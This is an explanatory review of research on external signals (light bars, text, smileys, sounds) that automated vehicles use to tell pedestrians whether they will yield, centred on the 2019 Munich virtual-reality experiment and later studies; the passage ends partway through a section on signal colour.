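# External signals on automated vehicles: how lights, sounds and horns communicate with pedestrians

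## How vehicles and pedestrians signal to each other

An external human-machine interface (eHMI) is any light, display, sound or other device that a vehicle uses to communicate with people outside it. Horns and turn indicators fit this definition, but researchers mostly use the term for equipment on automated vehicles, which a computer drives with or without people on board. The equipment would do the signalling that human drivers now do with hand gestures, nods or the horn.

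Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb of a two-way street with no crossing, and a car with nobody at the wheel approaches at 50 km/h. The pedestrian needs to know whether the car will yield, meaning slow and stop to let them cross first. At that speed the car covers about 14 metres a second. If it brakes gently, at a steady 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 32 metres and just over four and a half seconds to stop, and after one second of braking it is still doing 39 km/h. So for a moment the computer may already have planned the stop while the pedestrian cannot yet tell, and there is no driver to wave them across. Such cars are already on the road. For *It's just another car driving*, Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025) interviewed US residents who meet driverless vehicles on public streets.

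### What human drivers do

Implicit communication is movement that reveals a vehicle's intent, such as braking early or stopping well short of the pedestrian. Explicit communication is a signal meant to inform, such as a gesture, a flash of the headlights, a lamp, a line of text, a bell or the horn. Human drivers can use both. The usual case for eHMIs rests on the assumption that explicit communication matters in ordinary traffic and is lost without a driver.

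Drivers rarely use horns, lights or hand gestures to communicate with pedestrians, at least where researchers have counted. *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2021) reports on 701 encounters at six sites in Leeds, Athens and Munich in which a pedestrian and a vehicle reached the same space at about the same time. No driver honked, and two flashed their lights. About 4% of drivers made a hand gesture (19 of the 475 for whom the observers had data), as did about 6% of pedestrians, while 89% of pedestrians looked towards the approaching vehicle. When the researchers questioned some of the pedestrians afterwards, about half of those in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver. Whether vehicles slowed or stopped depended heavily on who had priority. At a Munich zebra crossing, about three-quarters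 of vehicles slowed for the pedestrian and more than half stopped. At a Munich site where people crossed without any marking, none of the 25 drivers slowed or stopped.

The count leaves out eye contact, though, because the observers could not be certain of it from the roadside and dropped it from their checklist after a pilot. Yet eye contact is the signal people most often claim to use. *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival* (Schwartz and Gronier, 2025) summarises a study of zebra crossings in which 84% of the pedestrians who answered said they tried to make eye contact with drivers, while 4% reported a hand gesture. Nearly all the sites in the three cities also had a speed limit of 50 km/h, and Lee and colleagues expect more explicit signalling on slower streets and in standoffs where each side waits for the other. Consistent with that expectation,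 the more recent *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, by Lee and Domeyer, reports that encounters begin with movement cues and that explicit cues become more frequent as the two parties get close.

My best reading of all this would be that movement does most of the work and explicit signals fill in at close quarters.

Researchers still dispute whether anything needs to replace that supplement. *External human–machine interfaces* (de Winter and Dodou, 2022) points out that human drivers can indicate a turn or sound the horn but have few ways to show whether they intend to hold their speed or slow down. Brake lights don't help pedestrians in front of the vehicle because they face backwards. An automated vehicle computes its plan in advance, so a lamp on its front could signal a change of speed before the change is visible.

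### What a signal can convey

The review *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication* (Rouchitsas and Alm, 2019) describes a prototype that signals both the vehicle's status and its intent with a single strip of lights along the top of the windscreen. The middle of the strip stays lit while the vehicle drives itself, which signals only that the computer is driving. To signal what the vehicle will do next, the lit part spreads to the full width of the strip when the vehicle is about to yield and shrinks back to the middle when it is about to set off.

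In another of the reviewed experiments, a car played the words "I see you" through a speaker. This detection message indicates that the sensors have picked up the pedestrian, but not whether the car will stop. A third team fixed signs reading "Please go" and "Stop" to the front of a car. These are instructions, which tell the pedestrian what to do. Finally, a warning, such as the sound of a horn, draws attention to a danger.

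Dey, Habibovic and colleagues (2020), in *Taming the eHMI jungle*, observe that a pedestrian may take a message that a car intends to yield as a request to cross. This confusion is serious on a two-way street, because the approaching car may be stopping while another comes the other way.

The choice of signal depends largely on whether the message is "you may cross" or "watch out." Someone waiting to cross is usually already looking at the car and has a few seconds to interpret a light. Missing the light delays them slightly, but a light that comes on when the car is not going to stop is dangerous. A warning has to quickly reach a person who may be looking at a phone or facing the other way. Missing it can be fatal, while a false alarm startles or annoys people, and the annoyance adds up if cars sound warnings all day outside their homes. A light can tell someone they may cross but cannot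 warn a person who is not facing it, whereas a horn gets attention but is a poor way to invite anyone into the road.

Most research concerns the invitation. *Investigating the Need for Explicit Communication*, to shorten its title, is one of the exceptions:

 in that video experiment, 25 people saw cars that were not going to yield, and both of the designs that conveyed this worked better than no eHMI. Even there, the viewers were already watching the car.

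Quiet electric and hybrid vehicles must make an artificial running sound at low speed so that people can hear that a vehicle is near. The equipment that makes this sound is called the acoustic vehicle alerting system (AVAS). An ordinary AVAS does not indicate whether the vehicle will stop.

### From a patent to seventy concepts

The idea of automated vehicles signalling to pedestrians is older than the term "external human-machine interface" (eHMI). Google's patent *Pedestrian notifications* (2015), with a priority date of September 2012, describes a car that uses sensors to detect a pedestrian who is about to cross. A computer works out whether the car should stop, slow down or yield, and the car then notifies the pedestrian with a sign, lights, a moving device or a speaker. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) calls it the first known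 eHMI patent.

Concept cars made the idea popular. In 2015, Mercedes-Benz presented the F015, which projected a pedestrian crossing onto the road. Nissan presented the IDS the same year, which lit up messages on its windscreen (Carmona, Guindel and colleagues, 2021, *eHMI*). The Swedish company Semcon followed in 2016 with a car that displayed a smile on its grille when it was going to yield. Academics then took up the subject, and the term eHMI appeared around the same time, according to de Winter and Dodou.

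Dey and colleagues searched papers, patents and company announcements up to June 2019 and catalogued 70 concepts for external signals on automated vehicles, though they did not claim to have found them all. Sixty-eight used visual signals, 48 of them exclusively. The most common design was a simple bar of light, with 25 examples. Concept cars have to look good in photographs, which may partly explain why the field became so visual. Of the 20 concepts that used sound, six used speech, nine used other sounds, and the descriptions of the rest did not specify the type. Forty-five concepts conveyed that the vehicle was yielding, and four conveyed only a warning.

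Dey and colleagues found evaluations of only 20 of the 70 ideas, each involving one automated vehicle and one other road user. Fifteen of the evaluations took place only in daylight. One study had more than 1,800 participants, and the other known samples ranged from 9 to 125 people.

The literature has grown a great deal since, but the imbalance remains. Among 620 publications from 2014 to 2025, Tran and colleagues counted 163 on light concepts, 153 on displays and 44 on sound. Four dealt with distraction. Carmakers have proposed some alternatives, including a Kia concept that uses an array of loudspeakers to aim sound in one direction, so that mainly one person hears it. Still, there is far less evidence on how to alert a distracted pedestrian than on how to choose a light bar.

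### How researchers test signals

The cheapest method is an online video. Participants watch a car approach on their own screen and report what its signal means or whether they would cross. Researchers can compare many designs with many people this way, but they cannot tell whether anyone would notice the signal on a street. The method suits sound particularly badly because participants set their own volume and a laptop speaker cannot reproduce a full-strength horn heard from 20 metres away.

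A head-mounted display puts the participant at a virtual kerb, with a car of the right apparent size. Researchers can repeat the same approach with and without a signal, and stage failures that would be too dangerous with a real car. But the participant knows that the car can't hit them, and usually has little to do except watch for it. De Winter and Dodou note that most eHMI research has taken place online or in virtual reality, where there is little to distract anyone. A test track or car park adds real braking and sound, but the volunteers are still alert and waiting for the vehicle.

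In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden person drives a vehicle that participants believe is automated. Researchers can take such a car into ordinary traffic and observe people who haven't been recruited for an experiment, but those people may not notice that the car appears to be automated. In one study that Lee and Domeyer describe, only 18.7% of road users identified the vehicle as automated. In another, 30% of cyclists noticed that the driver was missing, rising to 98% once the experimenters prompted them. If people behave normally around such a car, it may be because they think someone is driving it.

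Researchers who study real driverless vehicles on public roads do not have to fake the automation, but they control very little. They cannot easily switch a signal on for half the encounters, and serious conflicts are too rare for a small study to measure how often they happen. Interviews and focus groups help explain what people want and fear, but they are weaker evidence of what people will do. Carmona and colleagues add that respondents often have to imagine vehicles they have never encountered.

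Across these methods, researchers record whether people understand a signal, how soon they start to cross, where they look, and how much they trust the vehicle. The feel-safe percentage, a continuous measure, is the share of a vehicle's approach during which a participant holds a button meaning "I feel safe to cross". Willingness to cross, also measured continuously, is a rating from 0 to 100 that the participant gives with a slider as the vehicle approaches. A high value on either measure is desirable if the car was stopping and undesirable if it was not, so a signal that raised values equally in both cases would only have made people bolder.

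These measures also suit signals that give permission to cross better than signals that warn. To judge a warning, researchers would want to measure how quickly people looked up or stopped, and how startling or annoying they found the sound. Overreliance is even harder to detect, because people may need many encounters in which the signal was right before they trust it so much that they stop checking whether the vehicle is stopping.

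Tran and colleagues report that virtual reality studies tend to produce clear results in favour of eHMIs, while physical prototypes and Wizard-of-Oz studies give more mixed results. In one field study reviewed by Rouchitsas and Alm, passers-by in a parking area met a car with a light display on its roof. Most said they felt safer with a manually driven car, whether or not the display was there, and they did not find its signals intuitive. Most still thought external interfaces were a useful idea.

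## The 2019 experiment by De Clercq and colleagues

Probably the best-known virtual reality result in favour of eHMIs comes from an experiment at the Technical University of Munich. De Clercq, Dietrich and colleagues (2019), in *External human-machine interfaces on automated vehicles*, sent simulated cars past 28 people standing at a virtual kerb and recorded, from moment to moment, whether each person felt safe to cross. When a car was stopping, people felt safe for longer if it had a light, a face or a word on the front. When a car was not stopping, the signals made no reliable difference, so they did more than make people bolder. However, the conditions were very favourable to the signals, and the strength of any conclusion depends largely on how one judges those conditions.

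All the signals were visual, and no car sounded a horn, rang a bell or spoke. Participants heard background noise and passing cars through headphones, but every vehicle made the same driving sound, which varied only with speed and distance. The article mentions sound signals only as a topic for later studies, so it provides no evidence for or against them.

### What participants saw and did

The virtual street was a two-way urban road on a sunny afternoon, with no zebra crossing. German drivers must stop at a zebra crossing for someone about to cross, so including one would have removed the uncertainty the researchers wanted to study. Cars came round a corner at 50 km/h, about 90 m to the participant's left, and the far lane stayed empty.

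About one car in seven or eight yielded. Each of these cars began to brake 35 m away, slowed at a steady 3.5 metres per second squared, and stopped 7.5 m short of the participant about four seconds later. It stood still for 3.5 seconds, then drove off. The other cars kept their speed unless they had to queue behind a stopped car.

Some cars had no signal. The rest had one of four, each with one state for cars that were keeping their speed and another for cars that were yielding:

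- Front brake lights, which turned from green to light cyan.
- A moving light bar, which the researchers called Knightrider. It appeared only when the car yielded, and swept from left to right about twice a second.
- A smiley, whose neutral mouth turned into a smile.
- Text, which changed from DON'T WALK to WALK.

The researchers chose cyan because it has no established meaning in traffic and shows up well in virtual reality.

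De Clercq and colleagues also varied when the signal changed. It changed when the car was 50, 35 or 20 m away, which corresponds to 1.1 seconds before braking began, as it began, or 1.3 seconds after. By 20 m the car had slowed to about 34 km/h. They also used vehicles of three sizes: a Smart Fortwo, a BMW Z4 and a Ford F150 pickup.

Each participant met about 340 vehicles in half an hour. The analysis covered 90 of these, 45 yielding and 45 not, and the rest were there to make the traffic less predictable. The signals came in blocks. For example, a participant saw nine yielding cars with the smiley before moving on to another signal. The order of the blocks varied between participants.

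Participants had to hold down a button for as long as they felt it was safe to cross. The experiment first appeared in de Clercq's master's thesis (2017), *The Effects of External Human-Machine Interfaces of Automated Vehicles*, which reproduces the consent form. The form includes an explanation of the button and an instruction not to walk, but no explanation of the signals, so participants had to work those out for themselves.

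### Cars that stopped

For a yielding car, the feel-safe percentage covers the 8.42 seconds from when the car was 50 m away until it drove off again. The main results below include answers to two questionnaires that participants filled in afterwards. In one, they looked at still pictures of the cars and said whether they felt safe to cross. In the other, they ranked the five versions from 1 (best) to 5.

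| Signal | Feel-safe, yielding | Feel-safe, not yielding | "Yes" to picture of yielding state | "Yes" to picture of non-yielding state | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | 18.9% | 3 of 28 (one picture for both states) | | 4.61 |
| Front brake lights | 74.0% | 18.5% | 18 of 28 | 7 of 28 | 2.79 |
| Moving light bar | 74.4% | 16.7% | 17 of 28 | 4 of 28 | 2.46 |
| Smiley | 74.8% | 16.8% | 22 of 28 | 1 of 28 | 2.25 |
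| Text | 76.2% | 20.1% | 27 of 28 | 1 of 28 | 2.89 |

All four signals did reliably better than no signal when the car was yielding. Averaged over the nine encounters, none did reliably better than another.

The average gain was 9.6 percentage points. Over the 8.42-second period, this means participants held the button about 0.8 seconds longer per car (0.096 × 8.42). The average is this small partly because it includes long stretches in which a signal could hardly have mattered. The car was standing still for 3.5 of the 8.42 seconds, which participants could see for themselves. And when the car was 50 m away, about half of them were already holding the button, presumably because it would take 3.6 seconds to arrive at that speed and they judged this to be enough.

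The signals helped most before the car's braking became obvious. Without a signal, the share of participants holding the button fell below 10% when the car was around 20 m away, then rose as the braking became obvious. When the signal changed at 50 or 35 m, 11 to 20 of the 28 participants were holding the button at 20 m, depending on the signal and its timing, compared with one to five when there was no signal or it changed only at 20 m.

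At that point the car was still two seconds away at its current speed. Most of the extra people must have relied on the signal, because the same braking without one had convinced almost nobody.

### When the signal changed

People felt safe sooner when the signal changed sooner. Averaged over the four signals, the feel-safe percentage was 79.3% when the signal changed at 50 m, 75.8% at 35 m and 69.5% at 20 m. The 9.8-point difference between the earliest and latest change is about as large as the difference between having a signal and not having one. When the signal changed 2.4 seconds earlier, people held the button for about 0.8 seconds longer.

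An analysis in the thesis helps to link this effect to the change in the signal. When the signal was due to change at 35 m, participants held the button for 47.2% of the time between 50 and 35 m, against 48.4% with no signal, so the screen on the front of the car made little difference before it changed. From 35 m onwards, they held the button for 80.4% of the time with a signal and 68.1% without.

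It is less clear whether the late change, at 20 m, helped. It added 4.2 points to the no-signal figure, or about a third of a second. Using a rank-based test corrected for multiple comparisons, De Clercq found no reliable difference between a change at 20 m and no signal (p = .884). But another test in the same thesis, limited to the stretch after the change, did show a difference (85.6% against 79.2%). Most likely, a late signal helps only a little, because the car has already lost a third of its speed by 20 m and the signal adds little information.

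When the signal changed early, at 50 m, people were more likely to press the button before the car had started to slow down, when the signal was their only cue. This is harmless if the car always brakes after signalling that it will, as it did in this experiment.

The early signals might have had a larger advantage if the headset's display had been sharper. In a pilot, people could tell the signals apart only from closer than 50 m, so the earliest change came at the limit of visibility. Three participants also complained that the text was hard to read at a distance.

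Two later experiments also varied the timing. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) compared a signal that came on one second before braking with one that came on a second after it. These timings are close to the early and late conditions in Munich, although the study was mainly about people who trust a signal too much. In a much larger online study, Bazilinskyy, Kooijman and colleagues (2021) showed 1,434 people signals that came on at 35 or 50 m. They conclude in *How should external human-machine interfaces behave?* that the distance has "intricate effects related to onset saliency". Onset saliency is how strongly a signal catches the eye when it switches on. An earlier signal is not necessarily better, because a light that comes on while someone is watching the car may get more attention than one that has been on since the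 car came into view.

### Cars that kept going

For cars that did not yield, the period lasted 3.62 seconds, from when the car was 50 m away until it reached the participant. The feel-safe percentage was 18.9% without a signal and between 16.7% and 20.1% with one, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = .176). About half the participants pressed the button when the car was 50 m away, and all of them let go as it came nearer. De Clercq and colleagues describe the percentages as equivalent. A non-significant test on 28 people cannot establish that, but the highest and lowest figures differ by only 3.4 percentage points, or about an eighth of a second.

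The signal on a non-yielding car never changed, which affects how this result can be interpreted. The car came round the corner with a neutral face, or with DON'T WALK on its front, and went past in the same state, just like the filler traffic. The researchers argue that such a car gave participants no more information than a car without a signal, so participants had no reason to behave differently.

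That explanation fits the neutral face well but DON'T WALK less well. The text explicitly prohibits crossing, yet it did not make people let go of the button sooner, and it had the highest feel-safe percentage of the five. Perhaps people could not read the words at the distances where they were still pressing. Or perhaps they judged the gap for themselves and ignored the words, since nearly every car displayed them. Either way, the experiment shows only that signals inviting people to cross in front of stopping cars did not also embolden them in front of other cars. It does not show that a signal can hold people back.

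Vehicle size had a small effect here. People felt safe for 20.3% of the approach with the Smart, 18.8% with the BMW and 15.5% with the Ford, so the pickup cost them less than a fifth of a second compared with the Smart. With yielding vehicles the figures were 73.7%, 73.0% and 72.2%, and the main test found no reliable effect. (The article's discussion section swaps the large and small vehicles when it repeats the non-yielding figures. Its results section has them the right way round.)

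### Learning over nine encounters

The text differed from the other three signals in a way the overall averages don't show. With WALK, the feel-safe percentage was high at the first yielding car in the block and barely changed after that. With the brake lights, the light bar and the smiley, it started low and rose over the nine encounters, and the rise from first to last was reliable for each signal. Without a signal, it started low and stayed low.

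All four signals changed at the same moments, so in principle they were equally informative, but people had to learn what three of them meant. A lamp turning from green to cyan has no clear meaning until a pedestrian has seen a few cars stop after it. A smile is friendlier, but a pedestrian could think it refers to the car or to themselves. WALK is an instruction that anyone who reads English can follow without working out what the car is doing.

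The comparisons at the first encounter were post hoc. The text outperformed both the absence of a signal and each of the other signals, with p-values between .006 and .035. With four comparisons, a simple correction would lower the threshold from .05 to .0125, and only the comparison with the smiley would remain significant. The thesis, based on the same experiment, reported no clear learning trend and even slightly longer button presses at the first encounter. The learning curves come from a later analysis of the data, so they deserve less confidence than the basic finding that signals helped.

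The first encounter in a block was also rarely a participant's first with any signal, because most had already been through at least one other block. Anyone who had worked out from the smiley that a change in the signal meant the car was stopping could apply the same rule to the light bar. Someone new to these signals on a real street might find the wordless ones harder to understand than these participants did.

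Some evidence suggests that text takes learning too. In *Pedestrians' Understanding of a Fully Autonomous Vehicle's Intent to Stop*, Hochman, Parmet and Oron-Gilad (2020) showed 20 people simulated crossing scenes in which a car displayed a written message or a symbol on a red or green background. They observed learning over time with both text and symbols. Participants tended to look at the display before deciding, but they did not necessarily follow it, and they often hesitated when they did. It is therefore safer to limit the claim that text needs no learning to WALK in the Munich set-up.

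### Clear signals and popular ones

In the questionnaire with still pictures, 27 of the 28 participants said they would feel safe crossing in front of a car displaying WALK, and 26 said they would not feel safe if it displayed DON'T WALK. No other display produced as much agreement. For the smiling face, 22 participants said they would feel safe crossing and six were unsure.

The front brake lights had the worst result. Seven people, a quarter of the sample, said they would feel safe in front of a car whose lights were in the non-yielding state, although they had just spent half an hour with these cars and had seen this state on every one that drove past them in that block. The colour may explain this, since the lamp was green while the car kept going. The researchers chose green because respondents in an earlier survey had associated it with a moving vehicle, but a pedestrian may well take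 it to mean "go". The light bar also did poorly, though the test put it at a slight disadvantage because a still picture cannot show movement.

When participants ranked the signals by preference, the text dropped to fourth, behind the smiley, the light bar and the brake lights. The differences were small. The smiley had the best average rank, but slightly more people ranked the light bar first (eight, against seven each for the smiley and the text). Eleven people ranked the text fourth or last. Participants agreed clearly only about having no signal, which 23 of the 28 ranked last.

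These two sets of answers are consistent. By the time people filled in the questionnaires, they had seen nine cars show the smiley and stop, so they knew what it meant and could judge it on its looks. The text was also hard to read in the headset, which probably made it less popular. A survey of which signal people like best is therefore a poor guide to which one they would understand when they first see it.

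### From pressing a button to walking

The participants pressed a button but could not cross the road, and they saw no legs or feet when they looked down at themselves. Someone who presses the button when the vehicle is 20 m away might still wait another second before stepping into the road.

In *How Do eHMIs Affect Pedestrians' Crossing Behavior?*, Kooijman, Happee and de Winter (2019) therefore asked 24 participants to walk across a similar virtual street when they felt it was safe. Participants wore a motion-tracking suit, which also gave them a visible body in the simulation. The study compared two of the Munich signals, the text and the front brake lights, with no signal.

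In each trial, five cars approached in a line. Participants knew that the first two would never yield. The third car either kept going at 50 km/h or began to brake about 30 m from the crossing. If it had a signal, the signal changed as the car braked. The experimenters also made the gap between the second and third cars either tight or more comfortable for crossing.

With a 20 m gap, people left the kerb 0.9 seconds earlier when the third car displayed WALK than when it had no signal, and 0.7 seconds earlier when it used the brake lights. Both differences were clearly reliable, but the difference between the two signals was not. With a 30 m gap, people left 0.7 seconds earlier on average with the text and 0.35 seconds earlier with the lights, but neither result met the corrected significance threshold. A scripting error gave the no-signal cars a 30 m gap instead of a 40 m one, which invalidated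 the comparison at 40 m.

Kooijman and colleagues explain the pattern by whether people could cross without a signal. A 20 m gap at 50 km/h lasts about a second and a half, which is too short to cross safely unless the third car stops. A 30 m gap lasts over two seconds, and some participants started crossing as soon as the second car had passed. The signal therefore mattered most when the gap alone was too short.

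When the third car did not yield, people edged forward slightly and then held back, whatever was on its front. But they found non-yielding cars in the 20 m condition easier to predict with the text than with the brake lights, rating the difficulty 2.3 and 3.9 respectively on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 meant great difficulty. This is consistent with a quarter of the Munich participants misreading the non-yielding lights in a still picture.

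The walking experiment makes it much harder to dismiss the Munich result as an artefact of the button. It was also a somewhat tougher test in one respect, because the virtual street now had a zebra crossing, where people have more reason to expect a car to stop anyway. But it is not an independent replication, because Happee and de Winter worked on both studies, the signals were identical, and both samples consisted mostly of men in their twenties around a technical university. Walking also did not make the simulation feel more real, since participants rated their sense of presence about the same as those in Munich had.

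### Conditions that favoured the signals

De Clercq and colleagues accepted only people aged 18 to 30 from countries that drive on the right. Three-quarters of the 28 participants were men, and 22 were German. Nearly all of these students in Munich understood an English word, but that is little evidence that children, older people or people who don't read English would. Participants differed a great deal in how long they held the button. Those who held it for long without a signal tended to do so with one as well (the correlation was .85 for yielding cars), so the signals mostly shifted cautious and bold people by a similar amount.

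The participants also had little else to do. Traffic came from one side, only one car at a time mattered, and the weather was perfect. One participant found the experiment dull towards the end. Another noticed that the gap in front of the cars that stopped was always about the same, and sometimes expected a car to yield without looking at its signal. The gap before every measured car was four seconds, and no filler car had a gap that long, so a long gap meant an even chance that the next car would stop. This clue, which real pedestrians don't have, was also available when cars had no signal, so it cannot have produced the signals' benefit, but it may have reduced it.

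The experiment's most important limit is that the signals were never wrong. Only yielding cars changed their signal as they approached, so a participant could ignore what the signal depicted and be right every time by noticing any change on the front of the car. That probably explains why the four signals produced such similar results, and it makes the experiment a weak test of which one is best. Relying on any change would no longer work if several manufacturers put different signals on the same street. De Clercq and colleagues warn that a variety of signals could be dangerous and suggest that signals may need standardising.

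A later experiment suggests what people learn when a signal is less dependable. Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024), in *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, had 30 people in Leeds walk across a single-lane virtual road in front of a car that was slowing down. In most trials the car was stopping for them. In one trial in five it was slowing to join a queue at a traffic light further on, but it gave the same signal. The signal was either a flash of the headlights, which British pedestrians know as a sign of giving way, or a slowly pulsing cyan band around the windscreen, which they had no reason to know. The researchers did not explain either signal to the participants.

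Flashing headlights, the familiar signal, influenced pedestrians much more than the unfamiliar cyan band. The researchers examined crossings that began while the car was 6 to 39 m away, when it was still hard to tell what the car would do. When the car was yielding, people crossed at this stage in 34% of trials with flashing headlights, and in 21% both with the cyan band and with no signal. The band therefore made no difference here, although participants saw it on 24 yielding cars, far more than the nine that had been enough in Munich. Headlights were also the signal in 11 of the 14 collisions, all of which involved cars slowing for the queue. As the trials went on, people waited longer before stepping out in front of yielding cars that gave a signal, whereas participants in Munich had felt safe sooner with practice.

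## What a light, symbol or text should say

Pedestrians in Munich could rely on any change on the front of a car, but on a street with cars from several manufacturers, pedestrians have to understand what the signal means.

### Instruction or intent

Pedestrians usually cross in response to either the instruction WALK or an intent message such as "I am stopping", which describes only what the car will do. The intent message is correct as long as that car stops, but WALK is correct only if nothing else is about to drive through the pedestrian's path.

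The International Organization for Standardization published a technical report, ISO/TR 23049, in 2018 on how automated vehicles should communicate visually with other road users. According to de Winter and Dodou, it suggests that an eHMI should not instruct, and so do the human-factors experts whom Tabone and colleagues interviewed for a 2021 study. The worry is that a car with a human driver may arrive at the same moment, or that a bystander may obey a message meant for someone else. The report, which is non-binding, offers little guidance on appearance beyond staying consistent with existing vehicle signals. It also recommends that signals be noticeable but not distracting, without explaining how to achieve both.

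The case for WALK is that people understand it at once, as they did in Munich. De Winter and Dodou add that an instruction is safe if the vehicle can establish that crossing is safe at that moment, and they compare it to a pedestrian traffic light. But a pedestrian light is safe largely because the same controller shows red to the drivers, and a car cannot control other traffic.

An automated car may have a good view of other traffic. Zoox's *The robotaxi designed around you*, a brochure for a purpose-built driverless taxi, gives the range of the taxi's sensors as more than 150 m in all directions. A car 150 m away at 50 km/h takes almost 11 seconds to arrive, while someone walking at 1.2 metres a second needs about six to cross a 7 m road. So on a straight, open street, an automated car could check the far lane before it displayed WALK. It could not do this if a parked van hid the lane or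 a side street joined just ahead, and it could never rule out a driver suddenly speeding up. The display could switch to a message about the car's own intent in those cases, but pedestrians would then have to notice the difference between the two texts where confusing them would be most dangerous.

Displays that describe what the car is doing may serve pedestrians nearly as well as displays that tell them what to do. For the master's thesis *External Human-Machine Interfaces on Autonomous Vehicles*, Barendse (2019) mounted an LED display 80 cm wide on the front of a Toyota and tested it with 28 people beside a public road in Delft. The same people also saw the car in virtual reality and in 360-degree video. The display stayed blank, changed from WAIT to WALK when the car was yielding, or changed from DRIVE to BRAKE. As in Munich, participants held a button while they felt safe.

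With either pair of words, people felt safe for longer in front of a car that stopped and for less time in front of one that did not. The Munich text did not have the second effect. WAIT and WALK had larger effects on feeling safe than DRIVE and BRAKE. But Barendse found no difference between the two pairs in how near people let the car come before deciding not to cross, how often they changed their minds, or how much they liked the display. Barendse concludes that the type of information has a limited influence and that other considerations may matter more when choosing a design.

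Participants in Delft judged one car at a time, so the experiment could measure the benefit of WALK but not its main danger, which comes from other traffic. The benefit was modest and the danger grows with every additional vehicle, so an intent message looks like the better default on a two-way street. The objection to WALK is much weaker on a single-lane one-way street, where the stopping car blocks everything behind it, although a cyclist could still pass.

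### Whose viewpoint

Pedestrians may mistake a message about the car's intent for an instruction to them. If the word STOP lights up on the front of an approaching vehicle, it could mean that the pedestrian should stay on the kerb, or that the car is stopping and the pedestrian can cross. Similarly, GO could mean "you go" or "I am going".

A sad face is also ambiguous. If it is a message to the pedestrian, it presumably means they should wait. If it shows the car's own mood, the car might be "sad" because it has had to stop for someone, which would mean the pedestrian can cross. Text can be clearer because its wording can show whom it addresses. One team put "Please go" on a test car, and the word "please" means the message must be addressed to someone other than the car. "WALK" is also clear because it can only apply to the pedestrian.

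Researchers call a message egocentric if it takes the pedestrian's point of view (WALK) and allocentric if it takes the vehicle's (BRAKE). De Winter and Dodou list several signals for which participants confused the two, including the word GO in an experiment by Eisma and colleagues (2021), arrows in two other studies, and a red lamp. A red lamp on the front of a car could mean that the car is braking, as it does on the back of a car, or that the person looking at it must stop, as it does on a traffic light.

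Pedestrians seem to assume that an ambiguous message is about them, and to find messages clearer when they are framed from the pedestrian's point of view, according to earlier work cited in *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles from Pedestrians’ Perspective* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2022). In an online survey for the doctoral dissertation *Teaching Cars How to Speak Human* (Wesseling, 2025), respondents in China, Germany and the United States all preferred messages framed from the road user's point of view. This fits the larger effects of WAIT and WALK in Delft, though the survey measured only stated preferences.

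The tendency to read a car's message as an order makes some misunderstandings more dangerous than others. If a stopping car displays STOP to describe what it is doing, most people will probably take it as an order and wait a few seconds for no reason. But someone could step into the path of a car that displays GO to describe what it is about to do.

The experts want the car to display only information about itself, but pedestrians tend to read whatever it displays as advice. A full sentence such as "I am stopping" would probably suit both groups, but it has about three times as many letters as "WALK", and each extra letter makes the text harder to read from a distance.

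### Words, symbols and bands of light

Guo and colleagues compared words with several alternatives in a survey in China. Each design had a green version for "you may cross" and a red one for "you should wait". Participants watched animations of a car slowing from 30 km/h at a zebra crossing and rated the designs from 1 to 5. Usable answers came from 85 people aged nine and over.

| Design | Mean rating |
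|---|---|
| Text | 4.09 |
| Text with symbol | 3.86 |
| Symbol | 3.05 |
| Traffic lights | 2.99 |
| Moving arrows | 2.65 |
| Tick and cross | 2.51 |

The two designs with text were rated highest, and ratings for the other four did not differ reliably. People over 60 rated text higher than most younger groups did, and people without a driving licence also favoured it. The Munich sample included nobody over 60. Guo and colleagues attribute the poor ratings for arrows, ticks and traffic lights partly to the time participants needed to work out whether the sign referred to them or to the car. However, the study measured ratings, so its data do not support their claim that text leads to faster comprehension.

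Text is hard to write in a language that everyone understands in a city full of tourists, and young children cannot read it at all. De Winter and Dodou also report that researchers caution against text because people have to look straight at the words and concentrate to read them, whereas they can notice a light without doing either.

Text also has to be large enough to read from a distance. Someone with standard eyesight can just make out a letter that covers a twelfth of a degree of their field of view, which at 50 m means a letter about 7 cm tall. A pedestrian whose eyesight is half as sharp needs letters of about 15 cm. At that size, WALK is roughly half a metre wide and fits easily on the front of a car, but DON'T WALK would need well over a metre on one line, which is more than the whole width of the display in Delft. The message that forbids crossing is therefore harder to read from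 far away than the one that permits it, although a designer would want it to be easier to read.

Symbols avoid the language problem if people have already learned them. Wesseling tested displays, lights and sounds in virtual reality with participants from China and Germany. Displays with symbols worked best in Germany, while symbols and human-like designs both worked in China. A further experiment compared signals borrowed from traffic signs and road markings with signals meant to draw on innate tendencies that all people might share. Participants in both countries found the borrowed signals more intuitive. Pedestrians preferred the ones based on traffic signs, and drivers preferred the ones based on road markings. The type of signal did not affect how long people took to decide.

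These results seem to conflict with the mediocre rating for symbols in the Chinese survey, most likely because "symbol" covers too many kinds of sign. Almost everyone knows what the walking figure from a pedestrian light means, but a tick on the front of a car doesn't make clear what is being approved. Wesseling also found that adding a carmaker's branding to the symbols affected how well people recognised them, and recommends leaving it out. Some manufacturers argued for a compromise, because branding did not slow people's decisions.

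A band of light does not require pedestrians to read or to know a particular language, but some people do not realise that it is a signal. De Winter and Dodou cite three studies in which participants mistook lights for sensors. People may soon learn what a light means, as they did in Munich, but De Winter and Dodou also suggest that people under stress or time pressure may forget what they have recently learned and do what seems intuitive. That would be a reason to choose familiar signs, even if unfamiliar ones work just as well after nine encounters in a quiet simulation.

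Every display also adds to the clutter of the street. Tabone and colleagues quote a warning from the design researcher Don Norman and a co-author that messages on the outside of many cars would divide people's attention, so they might miss a critical one. Wesseling proposes leaving the display off whenever the car's movement is clear enough and lighting up a symbol only in ambiguous situations. This is difficult because the car would have to determine what the pedestrian finds ambiguous.

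### Why cyan, and why it can pass for green

Red and green both have strong meanings in traffic, but on a car it is unclear whether they apply to the pedestrian or the car. Green could mean "you may go" or "I am going". A regulator can in principle give any meaning to cyan, the neutral choice in the Munich design and many others.

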